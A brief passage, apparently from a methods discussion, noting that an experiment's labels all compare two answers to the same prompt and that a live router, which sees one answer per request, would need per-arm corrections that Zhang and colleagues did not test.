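Every label in the experiment, including the cheap ones, compares two answers to the same prompt. An operator could collect such labels before launch by running both models on a sample of requests. A live router gets only one answer per request, so it would have to estimate a separate correction for each arm from single scores, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.
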